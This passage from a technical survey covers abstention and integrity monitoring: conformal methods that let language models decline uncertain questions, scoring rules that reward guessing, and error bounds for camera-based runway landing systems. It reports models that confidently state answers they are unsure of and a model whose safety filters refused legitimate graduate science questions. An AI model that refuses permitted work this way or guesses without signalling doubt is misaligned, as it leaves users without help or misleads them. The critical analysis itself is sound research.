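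A small network that took each component's contribution as a separate input raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% of answerable questions to 12.7%. If the test contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as seems likely from the figures, the models still answered about 25% of the unanswerable ones, down from 30%. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering more of the answerable questions. The network also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two sets of questions that were not in its training data.

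This is good evidence that models don't use all the information they compute. It is weaker evidence about ordinary factual errors, because the study excluded wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Removing claims and withholding answers

A threshold on any of these scores can have a statistical guarantee if researchers calibrate it on labelled questions. Long answers need different treatment from short ones because a ten-sentence biography may contain nine true claims and one false one.

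Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality (2024) splits an answer into separate claims, scores its confidence in each one and deletes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, researchers find the lowest value for each calibration answer at which every remaining claim is correct, then choose among these values by rank, as in split conformal prediction. With a target of 90%, all the claims left in a new answer are correct with probability at least 90%.

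An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so a weak model can meet the target by deleting nearly everything. Xu and colleagues also object that the remaining text can be incomplete or misleading. If the system deletes the second half of "she was charged with fraud and acquitted", what remains is true but gives the wrong impression.

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to whole answers and introduced the name conformal abstention. Their method limits the probability that the model answers and is wrong. Xu and colleagues' 2026 version concerns the error rate among the answers given and lets the user choose what share of questions the model answers.

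The calibration step applies split conformal prediction to an uncertainty score for each of *n* calibration questions, where α is now the share of questions the model may decline. The answer rate is then at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(*n* + 1). This step doesn't require knowing which answers were right.

The correctness guarantee does use the labels. Let *c* be the number of calibration questions answered correctly, and let 1 − β be a lower limit on the share of correct answers that the threshold keeps. Bayes' rule then gives

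P(correct, given an answer) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)) × *c*/*n*.

Suppose a model gets 500 of 999 calibration questions right, and the user chooses an answer rate of 40%. The threshold admits 400 calibration answers, including 350 of the 500 correct ones, so 1 − β is 350/501, or about 0.699. The bound is 0.699/0.401 × 500/999, or about 87.2%.

The bound is barely below the observed rate of 87.5%, while a binomial limit with 95% confidence would be only about 84%. In the researchers' own check with Gemma 3 4B, correctness exceeded the bound at a wide range of thresholds.

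This procedure works with any uncertainty score. The "geometry" in the paper's title refers to a new score based on how the model's internal representation changes from layer to layer. Earlier research suggests that factual knowledge is stored mainly in components called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Xu and colleagues measure how much each MLP contributes to the representation, how far it rotates the representation, and how closely the result points in the direction typical of questions the model answers correctly. Rotation matters because, unlike a change in length alone, it can change which token the model ranks highest.

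The method calculates how far each token's measurements are from those of past right answers and from those of past wrong answers. A trained classifier uses these two distances to adjust the token's probability, and perplexity combines the adjusted probabilities into a score for the whole answer.

They tested the score on three models with three to eight billion parameters. The six datasets covered open-ended questions (Natural Questions and TruthfulQA), short factual and science questions (Simple Questions and SciQ), and reasoning (GSM8K and CommonsenseQA). With Gemma 3 4B, the average AUROC was about 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the best of the eight older scores. Adding a trained classifier to the older scores as well didn't generally improve them, so the gain apparently comes from the new measurements. However, the method used half of each dataset as reference examples and another 30%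 for training, which is far more labelled data than perplexity needs.

The main result is that, on average, 75.0% of the answers given were correct. The paper reports tests at answer rates from 10% to 90% but doesn't specify which rate produced the 75.0%, so the figure is hard to compare with other results.

### Choosing the error rate instead

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) let the user choose a target error rate and then find the highest answer rate that satisfies it. "Alignment" here means that an answer matches the reference answer. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv, they compute an upper limit on the error rate at each candidate threshold and use the most lenient threshold whose limit is within the target. If none qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

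They tested seven models with semantic entropy as the score and randomly divided the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. With an exact binomial limit and a target error rate of 5%, the models' average answer rates on TriviaQA ranged from 24% to 72%, counting only the divisions in which the method found a threshold. It found one for LLaMA 3.1 8B in every division, and 4.2% of that model's answers to the test questions were wrong. For Vicuna 7B, it failed to find one in 99 of the 100 divisions.

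In the one division where Vicuna 7B got a threshold, its test error rate was 5.7%, above the target. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which limits how often the method approves a bad threshold across all attempts, including those where it approves none. If a model almost never qualifies, its rare approvals are likely to come from calibration sets that happened to contain unusually few errors. A user who tries many models or scores until one passes should therefore expect it to have a higher error rate than it did in calibration.

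The experiments also depart from the proof by using the full allowed failure probability δ for each threshold instead of dividing it among them. The researchers justify this as testing in a fixed order, but that method requires stopping at the first failure, and their published algorithm doesn't. The measured error rates were still mostly below the targets.

Each of these guarantees also depends on how researchers decide whether an answer is correct. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou accept an answer if a program rates its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. Xu and colleagues use a similarity model first and then accept a rejected answer if two OpenAI models both consider it correct. Two sentences that differ only in a date can be very similar, and if the program accepts the wrong date, the calibration counts an error as a success. The actual error rate is then the certified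 rate, such as 5%, plus the rate of errors the grader missed. Navigation engineers can avoid this problem by testing against a surveyed antenna, whose true position is known.

### The incentive to guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2026) argues that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess. The paper first appeared in September 2025, and *Nature* published it the following April.

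In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Any such model can also classify statements by labelling each one valid if its probability is high enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that the pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a classifier could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

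Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Developers who select models by these scores will favor ones that guess.

Penalizing errors gives a model a reason to abstain when it is unsure. By Chow's rule, if a wrong answer loses *L* points, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the question, so that an unsure model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

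They illustrated the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered a question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they didn't. The paper reports accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1, and the difference between them is the share of wrong answers:

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
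|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and one third for the fourth, Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero, where the models used it to choose the better of the two answers. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

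This is convincing evidence that accuracy scores discourage abstention, but weaker evidence that they are the main reason models still make things up. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* lists two other explanations. One is a proof that every computable model must produce false output on some input. The other is that training on human ratings favors answers people like, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

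Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding abstention in training can make models too cautious, or teach them to abstain only on questions like those in the few available benchmarks. They prefer to leave the model unchanged and add a threshold afterwards. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how serious an error would be, so a model that responds well to stated penalties might still misjudge an ordinary request.

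### Scores of current models

At least one widely used leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, already penalizes errors. It tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1 for each error. The leader in late 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

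The leaderboard also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2, these figures imply a rate of about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. Neither model has one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so their accuracy can't be much above 65%. Each must therefore have left about a third or more of the questions without a full answer.

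Which of these models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Suppose a model with a hallucination rate of 4% gets 60% of the questions right. It would get 1.6% wrong (4% of the remaining 40%), for a net score of about 58, well below Claude Fable 5.2. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 3 instead of 1, its score would be about 55, and Claude Fable 5.2 would fall to about 43. The company that runs the leaderboard chose the penalty, whereas in navigation the alert limit depends on the operation. A hospital might choose a much higher penalty.

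A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

Newer models don't always abstain more. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, so wrong answers must have risen slightly more than right ones. A test that measured only accuracy would show this as an improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

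Developers' own error rates can be unstable, and an unstable figure is a poor basis for deciding how far to trust a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had fixed the numbers to reflect its best estimate of performance. Since the older model's rate also changed, the most likely explanation is a change in the measurement.

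### The cost of declining

Dong and Shinnou's results show how many good answers a system gives up to meet a target. The table converts their averages for a 5% target into numbers per 1,000 TriviaQA questions:

| Model | Answered | Wrong among those | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 716 | 30 | 199 | 85 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 670 | 26 | 238 | 92 |
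| Qwen2.5 14B | 621 | 25 | 316 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 238 | 9 | 608 | 154 |

LLaMA withheld 2.3 right answers for every wrong one, so abstaining was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer did good. For Qwen2.5 14B, the ratio was 5. That model was wrong on only 8.8% of the questions when it answered all of them, so with a target error rate of 10% it could answer almost everything. With a target of 5%, it withheld 38% of its answers, most of them correct.

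A better score would let the model withhold fewer right answers. If the score had separated right from wrong answers perfectly, Qwen2.5 14B could have given all 912 right ones and withheld all 88 wrong ones. A larger calibration set would help less, because it only reduces the margin allowed for chance, and the model's error rate of 4.0% was already close to the 5% limit.

Models also decline questions for safety reasons rather than uncertainty, and these refusals can be just as bad for the user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model whose safety filters blocked some scientific questions. Vals AI tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 93.18% when another Claude model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals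 as failures, accuracy fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The other model had correctly answered about 75 of the refused questions.

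## Has integrity monitoring been applied to neural networks?

Researchers have applied integrity monitoring to neural networks, most fully in systems that use a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway. In these systems, a network finds the runway's corners in an image, and a test adapted from RAIM checks whether they fit the runway's known shape. In August 2026, researchers added protection levels, but have tested them only in simulation and with a fault probability that nobody has measured.

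The confidence scores for language models all come from the model's own outputs or internal activations. The corner test also uses a survey of the runway, which comes from outside the network, so it can detect some errors that the network makes with full confidence.

### Checking the corners of a runway

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, start with a small crop of the camera image containing the runway. For each of the runway's four corners, their network assigns a probability to every cell of a coarse grid, then estimates the corner's position as the average of the cell positions weighted by those probabilities. If two neighbouring cells at positions 10 and 11 have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the estimate is 10.7. This lets the network locate a corner more finely than the grid spacing.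 The network also gives a standard deviation for each horizontal and vertical coordinate.

A program then looks for the camera pose (position and orientation) that best fits the four predicted corners. It has the real coordinates of the corners and the properties of the camera, so it can calculate where each corner should appear from any pose. It gives more weight to the corners for which the network outputs lower uncertainty. The residuals are the differences between the predicted corners and those expected from the best pose. The program scales them by the network's uncertainties and applies RAIM's chi-square test.

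The researchers used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation, all from LARD, a public collection of runway images. Three different networks had mean errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output layer. The system processed 30 to 60 images per second on an ordinary laptop.

Such small errors matter because a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that an error of more than two pixels can throw off the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach.

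The stated uncertainties in the 2025 study were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. This would make the position estimate's stated uncertainty more realistic but the corner test less sensitive. Each squared residual would be divided by 1.44, so a misplaced corner would have to be 20% further out to raise the alarm. This loss of sensitivity contradicts one of the paper's reasons for recommending slight underconfidence, which is that it keeps the test sensitive.

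To see whether the test could detect a fault, the researchers moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's predictions. The residuals for these altered predictions were clearly separate from those for the unaltered ones, which closely followed the theoretical chi-square distribution. This is good evidence that the test can detect a large error of this kind. But the fault was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often the network makes such errors or how well the test detects smaller ones.

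The test also gets worse as the corners' errors become more correlated, and it fails completely when they are perfectly correlated. If all four corners move ten pixels to the left, the image looks almost exactly as it would if the camera had turned slightly to the right. The program settles on that pose, and the residuals stay small. This corresponds to a satellite fault of the form *Gδ*, which looks like a real change of position. Similarly, if the network marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the corners would fit together perfectly and the system would guide the aircraft to the wrong runway.

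### Protection levels for a camera

The corner test alone doesn't bound the errors it could miss. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, add such a bound for each of the three position coordinates and three angles. It has the same form as in classic RAIM:

PL = *gλ* + *kσ*.

Here *g* is the slope of the most dangerous fault, *λ* is how much a fault can add to the residuals while still going undetected with the permitted probability, and *kσ* is the margin for ordinary noise.

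Each corner provides two measurements and the pose has six unknowns, so four corners leave two spare measurements. If one corner is faulty, the other three still provide the six measurements needed to find the pose, but if two are faulty, the remaining four measurements are too few. A system with four corners can therefore monitor faults in single corners but not in pairs.

The researchers simulated a camera 1 kilometre from a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long. They gave every pixel coordinate an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000 and assumed that each point is faulty with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They then added more points along the runway's edges:

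| Points | Spare measurements | Along-track protection level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | over 400 m |
| 20 | 34 | about 32 m |
| 30 | 54 | under 26 m |

A rough calculation shows why the bound for four points is so large. The distance estimate depends mainly on how wide the runway looks. With the simulated lens, the near edge is about 368 pixels wide and the far edge about 92. A one-pixel error in the near edge's width changes the estimated distance by about 2.7 metres, but the same error in the far edge's width changes it by about 43 metres. When all the corners are sound, the near edge fixes the distance to within a few metres.

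But if one of the near corners might be faulty, the system has to rely on the width of the far edge, which has a standard deviation of √2 pixels, or about 61 metres in distance. Here *g* is about 61 metres and *λ* is about 7, so the fault term is roughly 430 metres, while ordinary noise adds less than 20 metres. With more points along the edges, losing one near corner matters much less, because other points nearby can replace it.

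For comparison, the horizontal alert limit for an LPV-200 approach is 40 metres. A system that used only the four corners would have to abstain at this distance even if the network had located every corner perfectly.

Getting the aircraft's orientation from other instruments also reduces the bound. In a nearly head-on view, a small change in pitch looks much like a change in distance, so it is hard to estimate both from the image. At 2 kilometres, knowing the orientation reduces the along-track protection level from over 700 metres to under 140, and the vertical protection level to about 6 metres. But this calculation treats the orientation as exactly known, so it leaves out the other instruments' errors and faults.

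The allowed risk in the simulation is 50 times the LPV-200 limit of 2 in 10 million. With four corners and otherwise the same assumptions, the stricter limit would increase the along-track protection level by only about 19%, because a normal distribution has thin tails. The difficulty is in justifying a claim that the risk is that low.

### What would have to be measured before a flight

Engineers can base a satellite's fault probability on years of service records, but no comparable record exists for networks that find runway corners, so Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assumed a fault probability of 1 in 10,000. They say that anyone using the bounds in operation must first establish a limit on the network's real fault rate and check its stated uncertainties.

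Supporting a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent trials without a fault. The 1,261 validation images in the earlier study contain 5,044 corners. Even if all of them were independent and none was faulty, the upper limit on the fault rate would be about 6 in 10,000, six times the assumed rate. Corners in the same image are not independent, since they share light, weather and camera.

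The probability that several corners fail together matters even more. If corners fail independently, each of the six pairs has a 1 in 100 million chance of failing together, for a total of 6 in 100 million. But one of the paper's examples of a fault is a misidentified runway edge, which would usually move two corners at once.

Suppose the network mistakes a painted line 50 metres down the runway for the near edge. The system would then place the aircraft about 50 metres too far back, which is outside the 40-metre alert limit. From that position, the far edge should look about one pixel narrower than it does. This difference is smaller than the ordinary noise, so the corner test would almost never detect the fault. If this happened in one image in a million, the risk would be five times the LPV-200 limit. Checking points between the two ends of the runway could expose the mistake, provided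 the network didn't misplace them too.

That condition also affects the benefit of using twenty points. The simulation gave each point an independent error, but a single network working from one pair of painted edges could easily shift many points together. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of a plain average of all twenty is 1.7 times as large as with independent errors. The method can handle correlated noise if the correlations are known, so someone would have to measure those too.

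The tails of the error distribution need testing too. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added uncertainty estimates to a runway-finding network at Airbus without changing its predictions, so that engineers wouldn't have to revalidate them. A normal distribution fitted the pixel errors well on approach images. However, the check they suggest compares predicted and observed frequencies at levels from 1% to 99%, so it can't test the fit for errors as rare as one in ten million.

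They also found that the uncertainty in metres was less accurate than the uncertainty in pixels. One reason is that the conversion treats the relation between pixels and position as linear, which is a poor approximation when the runway is far away. Another is that it treats the camera's focal length and mounting angle as exact. Checking the network alone would miss both problems. To catch them, researchers would have to compare the final bound with the aircraft's true position, as satellite engineers do with a Stanford diagram.

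The simulated bound also applies to a single image, while LPV-200 limits the risk for a whole approach. At 30 images per second, a 150-second approach produces 4,500 images. If each had an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, the risk over the approach would be about 4.4%. Real errors probably persist from one image to the next, which would make the total risk smaller but each failure longer. Trilles and colleagues note that the multipliers used to calculate protection levels in satellite navigation account for this persistence. A camera system would need data on how long its errors persist, along with evidence that its warnings arrive within six seconds.

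*Beyond Dead Reckoning*, a 2026 proposal for tracking vehicles through road tunnels, rightly calls its computed limit a "candidate" bound until there is evidence about how often the bound holds, how often the system wrongly indicates that it is safe, and how quickly it warns. The camera protection levels are also candidates in this sense.

### Fog and other unfamiliar conditions

Uncertainty estimates that are accurate in familiar conditions can be misleading in unfamiliar ones. Klushyn and colleagues tested their camera-based landing system on a foggy approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, which was unlike the training images. The system failed in several frames, and its stated uncertainty did not consistently increase. A navigation system that combined this camera with other sensors would give too much weight to bad measurements. The researchers list navigation-level integrity checks and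 monitoring the input images as possible safeguards.

The corner test may help in such cases, because four badly placed corners often won't fit any pose. But fog affects the whole image, so it can cause several faults at once, and four corners can't provide a valid bound when that happens.

Klushyn and colleagues found that discarding the runway points a network is unsure about made the stated uncertainties of the remaining points more accurate. But with only four corners, discarding one leaves no spare measurements and the corner test can no longer detect anything, so a system that discards uncertain points has to start with more than four.

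The 2026 study by Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues monitors the network's internal features instead. The researchers split these features into 512 recurring patterns and separated those related to the runway's shape from those related to image style, such as haze or colour. They then trained a small classifier to detect when the network had not found enough of the information it needed. The classifier used 34 of the patterns and achieved an AUROC of 0.96, though on an artificial set of test images. It is meant to complement the corner test, which checks only the outputs, because European guidance on machine learning in aviation calls for monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and internal representation.

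### Bounds learned from data

The landing system keeps the fault list and risk budget of satellite navigation, but other researchers have replaced these with bounds learned directly from data. In an early example, *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, Gupta and Gao (2021) trained a network to compare a car's camera image with a three-dimensional map and estimate how far the car's assumed position was from its true position.

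Gupta and Gao also ran the network at 24 positions near the assumed one. If one of these is half a metre to the left of the assumed position, the error estimated there should differ by half a metre. After correcting for these known differences, all 24 estimates should agree, so disagreement indicates that the network is unreliable at that place. They combined the estimates into one error distribution, giving less weight to outliers, and read the protection level from its tails.

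With an allowed failure rate of 1 in 100, the bounds held about 99% of the time. When based only on the network's own uncertainty estimate, the sideways and lengthwise bounds failed 5% of the time, so checking nearby positions helped. But the protection level often exceeded the limit when the actual error was acceptable, and the paper lists these frequent false alarms as a weakness. Setting a stricter target than 1 in 100 either didn't reduce actual failures enough to meet it or made the bounds much larger and false alarms much more frequent.

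The test was also easier than real driving in one respect. Each assumed position was the true one shifted by up to 2 metres, so the data contained no gross errors, such as placing the car on the wrong street. Although the 24 estimates resemble 24 measurements, they all come from the same network, image and map, so an error that affects them all equally would not cause any disagreement.

### Conformal bounds for runways and positions

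Several groups have applied conformal prediction to navigation. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) uses it to enlarge the box that a network draws around a runway, so that the box contains the whole runway with a chosen probability. The later stages of a landing system need all of the runway's corners, and a box can overlap the runway closely while cutting one off. Two detectors scored about 97% and 98% on a standard overlap measure, but about 1% when the measure also required the box to contain the whole runway.

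The method measures how far each side of the box falls short on calibration images and moves that side outwards accordingly. It splits the allowed miss rate of 30% equally among the four sides, giving each 7.5%. The enlarged boxes contained the runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, above the target of 70%, and the stricter score rose to between 53% and 57%. Sides moved by an average of 7 to 12 pixels, depending on the version.

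A miss rate of 30% is useful for research but is 1.5 million times the LPV-200 risk limit. Dividing the miss rate among the box's four sides also increases the calibration data required. For a total miss rate of one in ten million, each side could miss at most once in 40 million cases, so the calibration set would need about 40 million labelled runways. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to a box in the image and would not limit the error in the aircraft's position.

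*Conformal Prediction for Regression Models with Asymmetrically Distributed Errors* (Vilfroy, Bombrun and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to locating a runway during landing. At some airports with very long approach ramps, the errors in the estimated angle lean to one side. If errors run from −1 to +5 units, a symmetric interval has to extend 5 units in both directions, for a width of 10. The researchers kept the sign of each error so they could set the two ends separately, which would reduce the width to 6 in this example. They also extended the method to maintain its target coverage for different recording conditions. This is closer to what a pilot needs than average coverage over all conditions, but it only helps with conditions that someone has recorded.

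Conformal prediction can also bound the size of satellite positioning errors, as in *Prediction of Global Navigation Satellite System Positioning Errors with Guarantees* (Kuratomi, Lindgren and Papapetrou, 2020). *Conformal Prediction for Indoor Positioning with Correctness Coverage Guarantees* (2025) extends the idea to buildings, where a learned system in a new environment can give a wrong position without warning. Unlike a satellite protection level, a conformal bound makes no allowance for faults absent from the calibration data.

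| Kind of bound | What it limits | Allowed failure rate in the tests | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera protection level | Position and orientation | 1 in 100,000 | Normal pixel errors, independent faults and a correct fault probability |
| Learned protection level | Position | 1 in 100 | A network whose predicted error distribution stays accurate in new places |
| Conformal runway box | Edges of a box in an image | 3 in 10 | New images exchangeable with the calibration images |

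The failure rate in the first row is smaller because the researchers calculated it from assumptions, while the other two are large enough to check by counting failures, so it doesn't show that the first method is the most reliable. A sensible system might use both kinds of evidence, with conformal or learned methods to check ordinary errors and a fault list to cover rare ones.

### Why a runway suits the method

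Valentin and colleagues describe their test as checking whether a model's outputs are compatible with known constraints, and they expect it to work for many other models. It probably will where the constraints are this strong. A runway doesn't change shape during an approach, surveyors have measured its corners, and the laws of perspective determine where each corner must appear from a given pose. If a network puts one corner in the wrong place, the other three usually reveal the error, whatever its cause.

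The same geometry converts an error in pixels into an error in metres. Without that conversion, engineers could detect disagreement between the corners but couldn't tell whether an undetected fault was dangerous. A protection level of 32 metres is meaningful because the operation has an alert limit of 40 metres. A runway also has many visible points, while the pose has only six unknowns, so engineers can add measurements until the bound is small enough.

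Gupta and Gao's system uses a map and expresses error in metres, but its 24 estimates all depend on one network and one image. The landing system has a milder form of this problem, because the same network finds every corner. Its designers could reduce it by finding some points with a different kind of algorithm or a separate infrared camera, but they would still have to measure how often the two methods fail together.

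## Which parts of the navigation design could a question-answering system adopt?

A question-answering system could adopt most of the methods navigation engineers use to account for risk. Its operators could set a limit to suit the use, divide the allowed risk among a list of faults, limit false alarms separately and plan what happens after a warning. The system usually couldn't compute a protection level, because wrong answers have no common unit of size. The accounting also depends on fault rates, which can change whenever the model, the documents or the questions change.

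### Limits that depend on the use

Yan and colleagues define a navigation system's alert limit, time to alert and integrity risk for a specific operation and period of exposure. A question-answering system's limits could likewise depend on how it is used. A hospital pharmacy might allow 1 wrong answer without a warning per 1,000 questions, and a quiz app 1 per 20, even if both used the same model.

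The unit of exposure matters as much as the numerical limit. If a pharmacist asks 50 questions in a shift, a limit of 1 in 1,000 per question allows about a 5% chance of at least one wrong answer without a warning during that shift. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per shift would be about 50 times stricter.

Dong and Shinnou's method already lets the user set a target error rate, but such a target limits only how often answers are wrong, not how wrong they can be.

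### Errors without a unit

A protection level in metres means the same thing to every user, but wrong answers have no shared scale. Suppose a question-answering system names the wrong author of a paper, gives a dose ten times too high and leaves an exception out of a contract summary. A librarian, a nurse and a lawyer would rank these errors differently, so a single bound on error size can't serve all three.

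A question-answering system could adopt error bounds and alert limits for numerical answers, though not for most others. If it gave a dose as 40 milligrams, plus or minus 5, a hospital with an alert limit of 10 milligrams could use the answer, but one with a limit of 2 couldn't. Conformal prediction can produce such intervals, but it guarantees how often they contain the right answer only on average across questions. A system that looked up the wrong drug could still return a narrow interval around the wrong dose.

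For answers in words, an organisation could write its own severity scale, from 0 for a harmless error to 1 for a dangerous one, and use conformal risk control to limit the average severity per question. A limit of 0.001 would allow one dangerous error per 1,000 questions, or ten errors of severity 0.1. The organisation would have to decide whether these are equally bad, and another might disagree.

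Most systems would have to use a confidence score instead. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, asks designers to attach a level of confidence to each output and check it against a level specified for the operation. This keeps a limit set outside the system, but the score indicates only how likely an error is, not how large it could be.

### An invented risk budget

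The following example is invented. A company runs a system that answers questions from its documents, and it allows at most 1 unwarned wrong answer per 1,000 questions, or 0.1%. Its engineers monitor three kinds of fault and set aside 0.01% for all others. They divide the remaining 0.09% equally:

| Fault | Share of questions | Allowed risk | Largest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document retrieved | 2% | 0.03% | 1.5% |
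| Right document misread | 3% | 0.03% | 1% |
| No answer in the documents | 5% | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| Unmonitored faults | 0.01% | 0.01% | no check |

The miss rate for a fault is the share of cases with that fault in which the system answers wrongly without a warning. For missing answers, 5% × 0.6% gives the allowed 0.03%. As in ARAIM, the faults must not overlap, so if the system retrieves the wrong document and then misreads it, the engineers count only the retrieval fault.

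The split can be unequal. If missing answers are hardest to detect, the engineers could give them 0.05% and the other two faults 0.02% each. The largest allowed miss rates would then be 1% for wrong documents, 0.67% for misreadings and 1% for missing answers.

If the three fault rates are twice as high as in the original budget, the risk rises to 2 × 0.09% + 0.01% = 0.19%. The rates could double without any change to the software, for example if customers start asking about a new product that the documents barely cover. To get back to 0.1%, the engineers would have to halve all three miss rates.

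Known checks miss far more often than these rates allow. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, models answered about 25% of unanswerable questions even with the best correction. If 5% of questions had no answer in the documents, these misses alone would produce a risk of 1.25%, more than 12 times the whole budget.

A stricter threshold would reduce the misses but reject many good answers. The signal they measured had an AUROC of 0.81. If its values for answerable and unanswerable questions followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that missed only 0.6% of the unanswerable questions would reject about 90% of the answerable ones. Rejecting only 2% at the same miss rate would take an AUROC of about 0.9994. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better, but 0.81 is very far from that level. Combining checks could help. Two checks that each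 miss 7% of cases would together miss about 0.5%, but only if they fail independently.

### Evidence for the budget

By the rule used for navigation, the engineers could support the three miss rates by testing about 200 wrong retrievals, 300 misreadings and 500 missing answers, provided every fault was detected. At the stated fault rates, ordinary use would produce any one of these sets in about 10,000 questions.

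Testing the whole system directly would be easier. Navigation engineers can't do this for their limit, but a company with a limit of 0.1% could. If the system answered or declined 3,000 representative questions without one unwarned wrong answer, that would support the limit with 95% confidence, and the company wouldn't need a list of faults. A system with a true risk of exactly 0.1% would pass only about 5% of the time, so the true risk would have to be well below the limit for the system to pass reliably.

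The fault list is still useful because it shows which check needs work and how the risk changes when one fault becomes more common. Engineers can also create faults on purpose. They could remove the right document for 500 questions and test the check for missing answers in days, instead of waiting for 10,000 real questions. Artificial faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, so it would make sense to use the direct test too. But at a limit of one in a million, the direct test would need 3 million graded questions, so the company would have to rely on the budget, much as an airline does.

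However many questions a test includes, a model may still behave differently on questions unlike them. Valentin and colleagues point out that the aviation software standard DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification, since tests can't show that errors are absent.

The allowance for unmonitored faults is the weakest number in the budget. A receiver can calculate its allowance for unmonitored satellite faults, but the engineers of a question-answering system can't calculate one for faults they haven't thought of. Supporting an allowance of 0.01% would take 30,000 graded questions without an unlisted fault, and if the true rate were 0.1%, these faults would use up the entire budget. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the same difficulty in aircraft. Engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and trace the effects of each, but the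 FAA warns that they may be unable to identify how a learned system will misbehave. It suggests extensive stress testing as a possible remedy.

A random audit would also help a question-answering system. Staff could grade a sample of the delivered answers, sort the wrong ones by cause, and add any cause that isn't already on the fault list. This is slower than the chi-square test that ARAIM uses to check its fault list, but it can find errors that cause no disagreement inside the system.

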